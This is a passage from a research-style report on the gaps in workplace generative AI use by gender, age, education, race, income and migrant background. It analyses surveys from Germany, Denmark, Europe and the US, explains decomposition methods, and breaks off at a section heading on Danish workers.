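OpenAI's first public data release does not show women's share of messages sent for work, although the company could report it. OpenAI uses a language model to label each message in its sample as work-related or not, and it publishes the share of messages from people with masculine and feminine names, but none of the release's 16 files combines the two. The files do show women's share of messages on particular topics, such as writing or technical help.

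### Records from employers and software makers

None of the records above comes from an employer. This is a serious gap because employers have data that the other sources lack. An employer knows each worker's job and team, usually has their sex on file, and can see who has a license for a tool such as Copilot and how often they open it. Those data could be used to compare men and women on the same team with the same license, without relying on workers to remember their own use or guessing their sex from first names.

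OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026 and includes the name-based figures, leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. Much of the heaviest professional use probably takes place on these. If men hold more of the technical jobs that use coding agents, excluding Codex makes the gap look smaller than it is. OpenAI publishes separate data on organizations, but describes them as covering industries and business functions.

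Company logs would miss staff who use a personal ChatGPT account because they have no license or don't want their employer to know. If women did this more than men, the logs would overstate the gender gap in use. Logs from one firm would also be weak evidence about workers elsewhere.

### Who might be misreporting

Small errors in people's answers could create a gender gap as large as those in recent surveys. Suppose half of all men and half of all women use AI at work. If 4% of the men who don't use it say they do, and 6% of the women who use it say they don't, a survey will show 52% of men and 47% of women using it. Pew also found a 5-point gap among employed Americans.

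The idea that men overstate their use has been tested only indirectly. If overstatement explained most of the reported gap in 2024, website traffic should have been split almost evenly between men and women, but men were well ahead. This counts against overstatement as the main cause of the early gap, provided that Similarweb's estimates of visitors' sex are roughly right. It is weak evidence about the much smaller gap in 2026. Men overstating their use or women understating it could explain the Shorenstein results, but so could a small panel or one with unusually technical women.

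Women may also hide their use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Women Worry That Admitting They Use AI Will Hurt Them at Work* (2026) describes a motive, but someone who hides their use from a manager may still answer an anonymous survey honestly. There is little sign of large-scale concealment for ChatGPT, since women make up about 50% of users in Pew's survey and 52% in OpenAI's records. Women could still often conceal their use at work, which those records don't separate from other use.

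Men and women may also have different ideas of what counts as using AI. The OECD.AI researchers point out that some respondents to Eurostat's survey may count the AI summaries above Google results, which chatbot traffic data do not include. If men were more likely to count them, which is conjecture, surveys would show a larger gap than browsing logs even if everyone answered honestly.

A better test would compare each person's survey answers with their own usage logs. The National Internet Observatory could do this for personal use, because its participants answer occasional surveys and share their browsing data. For use at work, researchers would need an employer willing to link a confidential staff survey to its software records.

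## Differences by age, education, race and income

The gap between men and women in using generative AI at work is much smaller than the gaps by education and age. In the seven-country survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of workers using it was about 25 percentage points higher among graduates than among other workers, about 14 points higher among workers up to 45 than among older ones, and 4 points higher among men than among women. The education and age patterns were similar in all seven countries.

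Workplace size matters about as much as having a degree. In the United States, 53% of people in workplaces with more than 250 employees used AI for their jobs, compared with 26% in workplaces with fewer than ten. The difference was smaller in Germany, France and Italy, where fewer people use the tools.

These gaps overlap. For example, a 30-year-old graduate at a large software company is in the higher-use group in all of these comparisons. Part of the apparent education gap may therefore reflect differences between large and small employers, or between office and manual work.

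### Education and the jobs it leads to

The education gap has been growing in the United States. Pew Research Center found that 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI in September 2025, up from 16% about a year earlier. The share rose from 20% to 28% among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, but only from 13% to 16% among other workers (The Spokesman-Review, 2025). The gap grew from 7 percentage points to 12, and graduates went from being about 1.5 times as likely as other workers to use AI to 1.75 times as likely.

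The rates are lower and the gap is smaller than in the seven-country survey, probably because Pew asked people how much of their work they do with AI, and someone who uses a chatbot twice a month may well answer "not much".

Graduates more often do the kind of work that AI can help with. In the 2024 data behind *From Exposure to Adoption*, 1.5% of European workers in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI used generative AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Workers also need a computer to use generative AI, and only 53% of European workers used one all or almost all of the time.

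Education still made a difference among people in the same occupation. The lead of workers with a tertiary education over their less educated colleagues was 2.7 points larger for each additional standard deviation of occupational exposure. This estimate accounts for workers' tasks, their say in decisions and the size of their workplace. It is consistent with education helping people learn to use the tools, but people who stay in education longer may also differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy trying new software.

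### Which gaps remain among people in similar jobs

The most detailed comparison comes from Germany. For Initiative D21's *Digital Gender Gap* (2026), a non-profit organization and the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency analyzed survey answers from 4,806 people of working age, excluding students and pensioners. Interviewers asked them how often they used AI applications such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and the translation tool DeepL. The answers cover both private and work use and date from July 2024, almost two years before publication.

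*Tabellenanhang zur Studie "Digital Gender Gap"* (Jahn, Matthes and colleagues, 2026) contains the study's statistical tables, which show how each gap changes after controlling for people's jobs. The job controls include the type of work, personal income, full-time status, computer and internet use at work, and whether the employer uses AI or offers training. The gaps below are in percentage points and refer to any use of AI. Every column, including the first, also controls for the other traits in the table.

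| Groups compared | Before job controls | After job controls |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1996 or later, compared with born 1956–1965 | 36 | 37 |
| University-entrance certificate, compared with the lowest school certificate or none | 27 | 16 |
| Men, compared with women | 13 | 10 |
| At least one parent born abroad, compared with both born in Germany | 9 | 11 |
| Household income above €4,000 a month, compared with below €2,000 | 4 | −3 |

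Differences in jobs explain none of the age gap and about two fifths of the education gap. Controlling for jobs eliminates the small income gap, which is unsurprising because the controls include each person's own income.

People often get desk jobs because of their schooling, so the job is one of the ways education leads to AI use. The fall from 27 points to 16 therefore does not mean that education matters less than it seems. The 16-point gap is the better figure for comparing people who already do similar work, but the 27-point gap better shows who in the population is being left out.

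Older people may use AI less because they have less experience with similar software, but this explains little of the gap in Italy. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* asked people whether they had used five older kinds of language technology, such as machine translation and voice assistants. Each additional kind nearly doubled the odds of using a chatbot. People aged 65 and over had 89% lower odds of use than the youngest group before adjusting for this experience, and 85% lower odds after.

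### Race and ethnicity

In the United States, Asian workers are far ahead of every other group, while Black, Hispanic and White workers use chatbots at almost the same rate. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026), based on the center's February 2026 survey:

| Group | Use for tasks at work (employed adults) | Any use (all adults) | Daily use (all adults) |
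|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 60% | 70% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 49% | 26% |
| Black | 36% | 49% | 24% |
| White | 36% | 46% | 20% |

Surprisingly, Black and Hispanic workers do not use AI less than White workers. Both groups are less likely than White Americans to have a degree, and people without degrees use AI much less. They are also younger on average, which may offset the difference in education. White adults are clearly less likely to use AI for some purposes outside work. For example, 10% of them get news from chatbots, compared with 17% of Hispanic and 18% of Black adults.

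Asian adults still lead when the center accounts for gender, age, income and education. It doesn't account for occupation, however, and Asian Americans hold a disproportionate share of computing jobs, so the 24-point gap between Asian and White workers could be much smaller among people who do the same work. The center also interviewed Asian adults only in English. If those who speak little English use chatbots less, the true rate for all Asian workers is below 60%.

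Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, even with a small sample. If Asian adults made up about 7% of the 5,119 people surveyed, roughly their share of the population, the survey would have included about 350 of them, perhaps 220 with jobs. The margin of error on the 60% figure would then be 6 to 7 points. A group that size is too small to divide further, for example into people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese descent.

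Workers' expectations of AI poorly predict how much they use it. In a poll by Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, 12% of Black workers and 4% of White workers thought AI would replace their jobs outright, but in the Pew survey the two groups use chatbots at work equally often.

### Income

Income has a weaker link with AI use than education does, at least in the German and Italian data. In Germany, after Jahn and colleagues adjusted for education and age, the rate of any use was 43% in households with less than €2,000 a month, 41% in the middle group and 47% above €4,000. In the Italian survey, 86% of people who placed themselves in a higher socioeconomic bracket used chatbots, compared with 78% in the lower bracket. Both studies include private use.

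Initiative D21 reports that the gender gap widens as household income rises. The share of men who use generative AI at all rises from 44% in the poorest households to 54% in the richest, while the share of women rises only from 38% to 39%. The pattern reverses for regular use by personal income, with a large gender gap among low earners and no significant gap among high earners. A woman who works part time and has a well-paid partner would be in the top group for household income and the bottom group for personal income, which could produce both results. Personal income is the more relevant measure for questions about work.

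The gender gap widens with the level of school certificate, but not consistently with other qualifications. Among people with the certificate needed for university, 33% of men and 18% of women used AI at least once a month. Among those with the lowest certificate or none, 11% of men and 12% of women did. But the gap was 6 points among university graduates and 7 points among people who had completed an apprenticeship. Carola Burkert, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with IAB-Forum that highly qualified men more often work in AI-related professions than similarly qualified women. If that were the main reason, the gap should be wider among university graduates than among former apprentices, but it was slightly narrower.

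### Migrant background

Among Germans with at least one parent born abroad, 50% used AI, compared with 41% of those whose parents were both born in Germany. One possible reason is that the interviewers gave DeepL, a translation tool, as an example of AI, and people who live with two languages need translation more. The survey covered only people who speak German, so it left out some of the most recent arrivals.

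Differences by nationality are harder to interpret because the samples are small. An estimated 44% of German citizens used AI at all, compared with 58% of citizens of a group of mostly western European countries that also includes Turkey and the United States, and 31% of eastern Europeans. For citizens of countries from which many people seek asylum, such as Syria and Afghanistan, the estimate was 43%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 67%, which is too wide a range to tell whether they use AI more or less than Germans.

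The European Working Conditions Survey, which supplied the data for *From Exposure to Adoption*, could give much better estimates of use at work among foreign-born workers. About 11% of its roughly 36,600 respondents, or around 4,000 people, were born outside the country where they live. The paper uses country of birth as a control variable when it compares other groups.

### Is the gender gap wider among the young or the old?

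German researchers found a smaller gender gap among older people, while Italian researchers found a larger one. In Germany, 50% of men and 31% of women born since 1996 used AI intensively, a gap of 19 percentage points, compared with 3 points among people born between 1956 and 1965. In Italy, the gap was 5 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 17.3 points among those aged 65 and over. The German pattern suggests that the gap could grow as today's young people replace older workers, while the Italian pattern suggests that it will shrink.

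The two studies measure different things. "Intensive" use in the German study means at least once a month, while the Italian researchers counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past twelve months. The German tables also report any use, which is closer to the Italian measure:

| Year of birth | Any use, men | Any use, women | Gap in points | At least monthly, men | At least monthly, women | Gap in points |
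|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 or later | 70% | 58% | 12 | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| 1981–1995 | 54% | 42% | 12 | 28% | 18% | 10 |
| 1966–1980 | 43% | 29% | 14 | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| 1956–1965 | 33% | 22% | 11 | 9% | 6% | 3 |

In Germany, the gender gap in using AI at all is about the same at every age in absolute terms. In relative terms, it is larger among older people, as in Italy. Women in the youngest group were 17% less likely than men to use AI, and women in the two oldest groups were 33% less likely.

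In percentage points, the gender gap is widest among the young, at 19 points. In relative terms, it shows no clear trend with age, as women were between 33% and 40% less likely than men to use AI monthly in every age group. The gap in points is widest among the young mainly because so many more of them use AI regularly, so it doesn't show that young women are further behind men than older women are.

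The Italian result has a more basic problem. The researchers estimated the gap at each age from a statistical model, and the one they report doesn't let the effect of gender vary with age. After adjustment for prior experience with language technology, women's odds of using a chatbot are set 56% below men's at every age. When the odds differ by a fixed proportion, the gap in percentage points shrinks as use approaches 100%. If 95% of young men use chatbots, the model's estimate for young women is 89%, a gap of 6 points. If 70% of older men use them, the estimate for older women is 50%, a gap of 20. About 92% of the youngest Italians in the sample were users, compared with 61% of the oldest, so the model would have produced a wider gap among older people whatever the true pattern was. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check the result by comparing men and women directly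 within each age group.

Their samples also differ:

- The German researchers used a random sample with weights to match the population. The Italians recruited 1,906 volunteers through social media, mailing lists and newspapers.
- Graduates made up 69% of the Italian sample but only about 15% of the Italian population.
- The German figures leave out students and pensioners, and the Italian figures include both. Many of the Italians aged 65 and over must be retired, and work or study accounted for only 30% of the ways in which users of that age used chatbots.
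- The German interviews took place in July 2024 and the Italian survey between May and August 2025, when more people had tried the tools.

The German evidence on age and gender is stronger because the sample is better and the model allows the gender gap to vary by age, but it can't settle the question for use at work in 2026. The two results could also reflect different stages of the same process. Young Germans in 2024 were far from universal use, which left plenty of room for a gap, whereas nearly all the young Italians who answered in 2025 were already users. If so, the gender gap in whether Germans use AI at all should by now have narrowed most among the young, while the gap in regular use might take longer to narrow.

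Burkert offers another explanation for the wide gap among young Germans. Young men, she says, more often work in technical settings where AI is routine, and they learn from friends who are interested in technology. The study gives this some support, because getting help from friends, family and colleagues was associated with higher AI use only among men. But that result combines all ages, so it doesn't show that such networks matter more for the young.

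### Missing comparisons

These comparisons don't show results for disabled workers separately. The German study's list of variables doesn't include disability, and Bick and colleagues break down their results only by education, age and sex. The direction of any gap is hard to guess, because tools that transcribe speech or draft text could be especially useful to some disabled workers, while others may find that an AI product doesn't work with their screen reader.

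Few studies report how traits combine, such as the gender gap among Black workers or among migrants. The 5-point gap between employed American men and women could be similar in every racial group, or wide in one and absent in another. Comparing men and women of the same race within one occupation is even harder, because a survey of 5,000 American adults would include only about 200 Black women with jobs, spread across many occupations. If about 40% of workers use AI, researchers would need roughly 1,500 women and 1,500 men from the same racial group and occupation to detect a 5-point gender gap reliably. They could get closer to those numbers by pooling many rounds of a survey that always asks the same question, or by using large employers' records.

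## How much of the gender gap comes from men and women doing different jobs

Men and women do different jobs, and generative AI is far more useful in some jobs than in others. This usually explains less than half of the gender gap. In three European surveys from late 2023 and 2024, job differences account for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap between men and women of similar background. The rest is a gap between men and women in the same job, although the surveys differ in how precisely they define a job.

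### Splitting a gap in two

Imagine a workforce with only two jobs, A and B.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in job A | 60% | 52% |
| Use of AI in job B | 20% | 20% |
| Share who work in job A | 50% | 40% |
| Use of AI overall | 40% | 32.8% |

The overall rate for each gender is the average of its rates in the two jobs, weighted by the share of that gender in each job. For men, that is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, and for women 0.4 × 52 + 0.6 × 20 = 32.8. The gap is 7.2 percentage points.

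If women kept their own jobs but used AI as often as the men in those jobs, their overall rate would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36%. That is 4 points below the men's rate, because fewer women work in job A. The other 3.2 points of the gap come from women's lower use within job A (0.4 × 8 = 3.2). Job mix therefore accounts for 4 of the 7.2 points, or 56% of the gap.

That percentage depends on an arbitrary choice. If the women instead kept their own rates of use but moved into the men's mix of jobs, job mix would account for 3.2 points and lower use within job A for 4, so the share due to job mix would fall to 44%. Both answers are correct. They differ by 0.8 points because a woman who moved from B to A would join a job in which women use AI less than men, and that effect can be counted under either job mix or lower use within job A.

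Economists call this method an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a version in 1973. Bick and colleagues used it for the gap between the United States and Europe. For the gender gap, researchers more often use a regression that compares men and women within each job and averages the results. In the example, with equal numbers of men and women, this gives a within-job gap of about 3.6 points. They then add more traits one step at a time to see how the gap changes. The order matters here too, because traits overlap. If graduates mostly work in job A, the part of the gap that education and job both explain is attributed to whichever is added first.

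### Danish workers in the same occupation

The most detailed comparison comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed people in 11 occupations with tasks that ChatGPT could speed up:

- accountants, financial advisers, legal professionals and human resources staff
- marketing professionals, journalists and teachers
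- software developers and IT support staff
- office clerks and customer service staff

Statistics Denmark invited about 100,000 of these workers to take the survey between November 2023 and January 2024, and about 18,000 completed it. The researchers linked the answers to official registers of each person's age, pay, wealth, employer and years in the occupation instead of relying on people's own accounts of their careers. They asked only about ChatGPT, but at the time it received 98% of Danish visits to the five most popular chatbots.

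Overall, 41% of respondents had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 12% of financial advisers to 65% of marketing professionals. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than men in the same occupation. Since about half of the respondents were women, this implies that roughly 48% of men and 32% of women had used it, which makes women a third less likely to have done so. Men were more likely than women to have used it in all 11 occupations.

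The 16-point gap is between men and women in the same occupation, so it doesn't measure the effect of men and women doing different jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard also report the gap without limiting the comparison to people in the same occupation. All the figures below are adjusted for age, experience, pay and wealth, and each row adds to the adjustments in the row above.

| Comparison | Gap in points |
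|---|---|
| Across all 11 occupations | 17.6 |
| Within the same occupation | 13.8 |
| Also accounting for the importance of particular tasks | 12.8 |
| Also within the same workplace | 11.8 |

Comparing men and women in the same occupation reduces the 17.6-point gap by 3.8 points. Men and women with the same job title may still do different tasks, so the researchers asked workers how important each of six typical tasks in their occupation was in their own job. Accounting for these answers reduces the gap by only one more point. Comparing people in the same workplace reduces it by another point, which could reflect differences in rules and software between employers. Together, the three steps account for a third of the gap.

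The last figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. It comes from a regression that adjusts for tasks and workplaces separately, so it doesn't compare each woman with a man who does the same work in the same workplace. Still, most of the gap clearly remains after these adjustments, so it must have other causes. For example, women more often said they needed training.

Differences in school grades don't explain the gap. Among about 3,100 workers aged 22 to 38 whose school grades were on record, women were 22 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Adjusting for grades, years of schooling and other traits didn't change the gap, and also adjusting for tasks and workplaces reduced it only to 20 points. The gap was wider among these younger workers than in the whole sample, and in Germany the gap in monthly use was also wider among younger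 workers.

The gap was also relatively wider for more committed use. These figures compare people in the same occupation and adjust for age, experience, pay and wealth:

| Measure of use | Average rate | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used, for any purpose | 55% | 18.2 | 33% |
| Ever used for work | 40% | 13.8 | 35% |
| Used for work in the past two weeks | 27% | 11.9 | 44% |
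| Pays for a subscription | 6% | 4.1 | 67% |

Fewer than one in five of the invited workers completed the survey, so those who did may not have been typical. To test this, the researchers offered randomly chosen groups the chance to win prizes of different sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes led more people to respond, but those groups reported about the same use of ChatGPT as the others. If people who needed more persuasion to respond used it much less, the groups offered larger prizes should have reported lower average use. This suggests that the low response rate didn't greatly distort the overall rate of use, though it doesn't directly test whether reluctant men and reluctant women differ.

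Denmark's official surveys suggest that a gap this large is unusual for a digital tool. In 2023, no other use of the internet there showed nearly as large a difference between men and women. The only comparable case the researchers found was downloading software between 2008 and 2011, which 62% of men and 42% of women did. That gap was across the whole population, whereas the ChatGPT gap is between men and women in the same occupation.

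These results can't show how much job mix matters across a whole workforce, because the survey deliberately covered only 11 occupations exposed to AI. It included no nurses, cleaners, drivers or builders. If men and women differ in how often they hold jobs that hardly use AI, the survey will miss most of that effect.

### The whole workforce in 35 countries

Golo Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* is better suited to this question because it covers every kind of job, although it measures each job less precisely. It uses face-to-face interviews, most of them from the first half of 2024, with a random sample of about 36,600 workers. Interviewers asked workers whether they used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave examples such as ChatGPT and Midjourney.

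Among men, 13.8% said yes, compared with 9.7% of women. The gap is only 4.1 points because few people used AI at work at all, but it means women were about 30% less likely than men to do so. Men were ahead in the large majority of countries. Henseke then holds more and more traits constant:

| Traits held constant | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Country, age and whether born abroad | 4.3 |
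| Also education and seniority | 5.6 |
| Also occupation, computer use and type of tasks | 4.4 |
| Also employment status, part-time work, industry and workplace size | 4.0 |

The gap is wider between men and women with similar education and seniority than between working men and women overall, probably because working women are better educated than working men, and educated people use AI more. Suppose 40% of women and 30% of men have degrees, and having one raises use by 20 points. Education alone would then put women 2 points ahead. If women are 4 points behind overall, they must be about 6 points behind men with the same education.

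Henseke next compares men and women in the same broad occupation who use computers about as much and do similar kinds of work. The measures of work include how much problem-solving a job involves, how repetitive it is and how freely workers can choose their methods. Accounting for these factors reduces the gap from 5.6 points to 4.4. Also accounting for industry, workplace size and working arrangements reduces it to 4.0.

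How much of the gap jobs explain depends on the starting point. Women's education and seniority raise their use of AI by about as much as their jobs lower it, so the gap hardly changes between the second row and the last. Between men and women with the same education and seniority, the gap is 5.6 points, and jobs account for 1.6 points of it, or 29%. In the German survey of July 2024, job controls similarly reduce the gap from 13 points to 10, a drop of 23%.

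### Why the gap is widest in the most exposed jobs

Henseke also sorted occupations into fifths by their exposure to generative AI. Refuse workers and food preparation assistants are near the bottom, and IT and legal professionals are near the top. With the other traits held constant, women in the least exposed fifth were half a point ahead of men, which is well within the margin of error. Men led by 2 to 4 points in each of the middle three fifths, and by 7.5 points in the most exposed fifth.

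As with the wide gap among young Germans, the 7.5-point gap in the most exposed fifth is partly due to higher overall use, which is about 25% there and 1.5% in the least exposed fifth. If men and women were equally numerous in the most exposed fifth, roughly 29% of men and 21% of women would be users. Women would then be about 26% less likely than men to use AI, close to the 30% in the workforce as a whole. The result therefore shows that most of the shortfall in female users is in the most exposed jobs, but it doesn't show that women in those jobs are especially reluctant to use AI, relative to men.

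The same conversion brings the Danish and European results closer together. The Danish gap is 11.8 points and the European gap is 7.5, but about 40% of the Danish workers had used ChatGPT for work. Danish women were therefore about 26% less likely than men to have used it, the same as in the European results. The exact match is a coincidence, since the surveys asked different questions and adjusted for different traits, but both suggest that women in exposed jobs were about a quarter less likely to use the tools than men in similar jobs.

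### Exposed jobs are not mainly men's jobs

Men don't hold most of the jobs in which AI is useful, which may limit how much of the gap job mix can explain. Tåg, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, found that Swedish women are overrepresented in the occupations that researchers expect generative AI to affect most. In Germany, *AI Transformation Potential Impacts Both Men and Women in the Labor Market* (2026) found a fairly even balance of men and women in most occupations with high potential for AI. The least affected jobs include some held mostly by women, such as childcare, and some held mostly by men, such as construction.

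*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) gives an exact breakdown of a related gap, the difference in how much of men's and women's work AI could take over rather than just assist with. Women's exposure on this measure is 1.77 points higher on average, mainly because of the occupations they hold. In 14 low-income countries, occupational differences alone would make women's exposure 1.76 points higher than men's, but differences between countries in the exposure of the same occupations reduce the gap to 1.07 points.

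If workers used AI in proportion to their jobs' exposure to it, job mix would often push women's use above men's. In practice it doesn't, partly because some exposed jobs, such as clerical work, have low rates of use. Researchers need actual rates of use in each job to estimate how job mix affects the gender gap, because an estimate based on exposure scores could even have the wrong direction.

### When job mix accounts for most of a gap

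Job mix matters much more in *AI at Work*, a survey by Generation, an organization that trains people for entry-level jobs. Generation asked 5,549 people who had completed its programs in 2023 and 2024 whether they used AI in their jobs. About 95% of them were in seven low- and middle-income countries, including India, Kenya and Brazil. Among men, 81.3% said they used AI at work, compared with 58.8% of women, a gap of 22.5 points.

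Generation attributes the gap to the large number of women it trains for skilled trades, such as operating sewing machines, where hardly anyone uses AI. A hypothetical example shows how this could account for the whole gap. Suppose 10% of people in the trades and 85% of people in other jobs use AI, with no difference between men and women in either group. If 5% of the men and 35% of the women work in the trades, then 81% of men and 59% of women use AI overall.

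Job mix probably doesn't explain the entire gap, because Generation also found that more men than women used AI in every sector. The difference was small in technology jobs, according to Human Resources Online's *AI adoption higher among men than women*. Calculating exactly how much of the gap job mix explains would require the number of men and women in each sector and their rates of use.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Generation describes its respondents as about evenly split between men and women, which would put overall use at about 70%, but it reports 65%. Women would have to make up more than 70% of the people used to calculate the men's and women's rates for the overall figure to be 65%. The gap of 22.5 points also reflects Generation's courses more than these countries' workforces. A training organization that sent fewer women into sewing and more into customer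 service would report a much smaller gap, even if nobody's attitude to AI changed.

Standard controls can account for a whole gap in AI use when differences in jobs and education are the reason for it, as with the political gap in the United States. Marginal Revolution's *The politics of using AI* (2026) quotes research based on Gallup data from late 2025, in which 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly. That gap is about as large as recent gender gaps among American workers, but it disappears among people with the same education, industry and occupation. In Europe in 2024, the gender gap remained in a similar comparison.

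### Broad job codes and too many controls

A gap within an occupational group could still come from men and women doing different jobs if the group is too broad. The European analysis uses about 40 groups, one of which contains accountants, financial advisers, human resources specialists and marketing professionals. In the Danish survey, 65% of marketing professionals had used ChatGPT for work, but only 12% of financial advisers had. Suppose a group contained only those two jobs, with half of the men and 40% of the women in marketing. The share using AI would be 5.3 percentage points higher among men, even if men and women in the same job were equally likely to use it. If a larger share of women than men worked in marketing, the broad group would instead hide a real gap.

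Henseke's measures of computer use and type of work should remove some of this error, and the Danish results suggest that what remains may be modest. The 11 occupations in the Danish study were narrower, and accounting for six tasks in each changed the gap by only a point. But two teachers who both consider lesson planning very important would look the same in the survey on that task, even if one spends an hour a week on it and the other spends ten.

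Controlling for more job differences can hide unequal access to AI. In a hypothetical company, 60% of managers and 20% of other staff use AI, with no difference between men and women at either level. Half of the men are managers but only a quarter of the women are, so 40% of men and 30% of women use AI overall. Controlling for seniority removes this 10-point gap, which correctly shows that men and women at the same level use AI equally. But if the company gives AI licenses mainly to managers and promotes men faster, women still have less access to AI because of its practices. The 10-point gap is therefore the relevant figure for judging whether those practices hold women back.

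The Danish figures also adjust for earnings, which raises the same problem. Higher earners were more likely to use ChatGPT. If women earn less because they get fewer senior assignments, and those assignments give people more reason to use AI, the adjustment hides one way the gap arises. AI can hardly have caused the differences in pay, because the earnings are from 2022 and ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year.

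Results that control for tasks are harder to interpret because people in both studies described their tasks in the same survey as their AI use. A worker who starts using ChatGPT may take on more writing and analysis as a result. If more men than women do this, controlling for tasks removes some of the real difference in use, and the remaining gap is too small.

The people who enter a job also differ in ways these surveys don't record. For instance, fewer women than men become software developers, so the women who do may be more interested in new technology than women in general. If so, the gap among developers would be smaller than if as many women as men joined the field.

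### What has probably changed since 2024

Far fewer people used AI at work when the two main studies were done, before 2025. Bick and colleagues found an average gap of 4 points in their survey of 2025 and 2026, but they compared men and women across all jobs, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gap remains between men and women in the same occupation.

The earlier European results allow a rough guess. In 2024, women's education and seniority roughly offset the effect of their jobs, so the gap was about 4 points with or without the full set of controls. If these effects still offset each other in 2025 and 2026, women were still about 4 points behind men with similar education in similar jobs. At the current level of use, they would be about 11% less likely than those men to use AI, down from nearly 30% in the 2024 data. The guess could easily be off by a few points, because the newer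 survey covers different countries and recruited people online. Bick and colleagues recorded occupation, industry and workplace size, so their data could be used to measure this gap directly.

Their results show that broad job categories are a limited guide to who uses AI. Among employees, age, education and sex account for 9% to 14% of the variation in use, depending on the country. Adding occupation, industry and workplace size raises that to only 16% to 19%. The share of variation explained is usually low for yes-or-no outcomes, but much of the remaining variation could still be between people with similar jobs.

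## Knowledge, confidence and concern about risk

Men and women in similar jobs still differ in how much they use generative AI, so their jobs can't fully explain the gap. Two common explanations are that women know less about the tools or feel less confident with them, and that they worry more about the risks. On average, women rate their knowledge lower than men do and express more concern. It is much less certain how far either difference causes the gap, because people also learn about AI and come to trust it by using it.

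### Self-rated knowledge in an American survey

*The gen AI gender gap* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024) uses answers from 890 American heads of household, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed in February 2024. In the previous twelve months, 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI tools, and 19% of men and 12% of women used them weekly. On a scale from 1 to 7, men rated their own knowledge of the tools at 3.40 on average, and women rated theirs at 2.71.

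The researchers estimated how large the gap in any use would be between men and women who gave similar answers to other questions:

| Traits held constant | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Age, education, income, race, employment and other background traits | 10.4 |
| Background traits, plus privacy and trust | 7.5 |
| Background traits, plus expected benefits and risks for one's job | 8.4 |
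| Background traits, plus self-rated knowledge | 0.5 |

The last three rows each add one set of answers to the background traits. The effects of these sets overlap, since people who know more about AI also tend to trust it more, so the three reductions add up to more than the whole gap. To divide the gap among the sets, Aldasoro and colleagues used economist Jonah Gelbach's decomposition, which gives the same result whichever set is added first. Knowledge accounted for 74% of the explained gap, and the other two sets for about 13% each.

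That 74% is a share of the gap that remains after adjusting for background traits. If adjusting for the full set of answers removes all 10.4 points of that remaining gap, knowledge accounts for about 7.7 of them, or 62% of the original 12.5-point gap.

The estimate is also imprecise. The 0.5-point gap between equally knowledgeable men and women has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gap could still be substantial.

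The averages also give little evidence that women in this survey worried more than men about their data or their jobs. Men and women gave the risk of data breaches the same average rating, 5.71 out of 7, although Aldasoro and colleagues write that men have fewer privacy concerns and see lower risks. Men put the chance of losing their own job to AI at 11%, and women put it at 8%. But women's trust in AI, relative to a human, was lower than men's in all five areas the survey covered, and the difference was largest for medicine. Women also saw a smaller chance that AI would make them more productive at work (19%, compared with 26% for men).

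### Does knowledge lead to use, or use to knowledge?

Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year will probably rate their knowledge of it higher than someone who has never opened it. If self-rated knowledge were only a result of use, it could not explain why some people use AI and others don't. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and use are correlated and that their results may not be causal.

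Men's greater use of AI can't fully explain why they rated their knowledge higher than women did. Their average rating was 0.69 points higher, and the share who had used AI was 13 percentage points higher. For the difference in use to produce the whole difference in ratings, users would have to rate themselves 5.3 points above non-users (0.69 ÷ 0.13). Since half of the men were users and men's average rating was 3.40, male non-users would then average 0.75, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

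The rest of the difference in ratings has three likely explanations. Men who use AI use it more often than women who do, which gives them more practice. Men may also learn more about it from other sources, such as work or friends. Or they may rate themselves higher than women with the same knowledge. In that case, a man who chooses 4 knows less than a woman who chooses 4, and comparing them makes the gap in use look smaller than it is.

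Some evidence points to a gender difference in skill as well as in self-rating. Humlum and Vestergaard, the researchers behind the Danish survey, cite an experiment with 514 university students in Norway in which women were less proficient at writing instructions for ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that women are less familiar with AI tools and less persistent when they use them. But prompting and persistence also improve with practice, so these findings don't show whether the differences cause lower use or result from it.

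Broader measures of knowledge explain much less of the gap. In the 2024 survey behind *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, about 71% of British adults said they could explain what AI is. Among them, 23.2% of men and 17.7% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. This 5.6-point gap is almost the same as the 5.7-point gap among all respondents. Among the smaller group who said they could explain AI in detail, the gap was 7.7 points.

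In Germany, the gap in any use was 10 points after accounting for jobs. According to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a gap of 8% remained when the researchers also accounted for skills and attitudes. If the 8% means percentage points, skills and attitudes together explain only about 2 points beyond what jobs explain.

The American result may depend on how closely the question was tied to using the tools. Rating one's knowledge of generative AI tools is close to reporting experience with them, whereas a person can explain what AI is after reading a newspaper. Hands-on familiarity seems to matter more than general understanding, but people mostly gain it by using AI.

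### Danish workers who saw the benefit and held back

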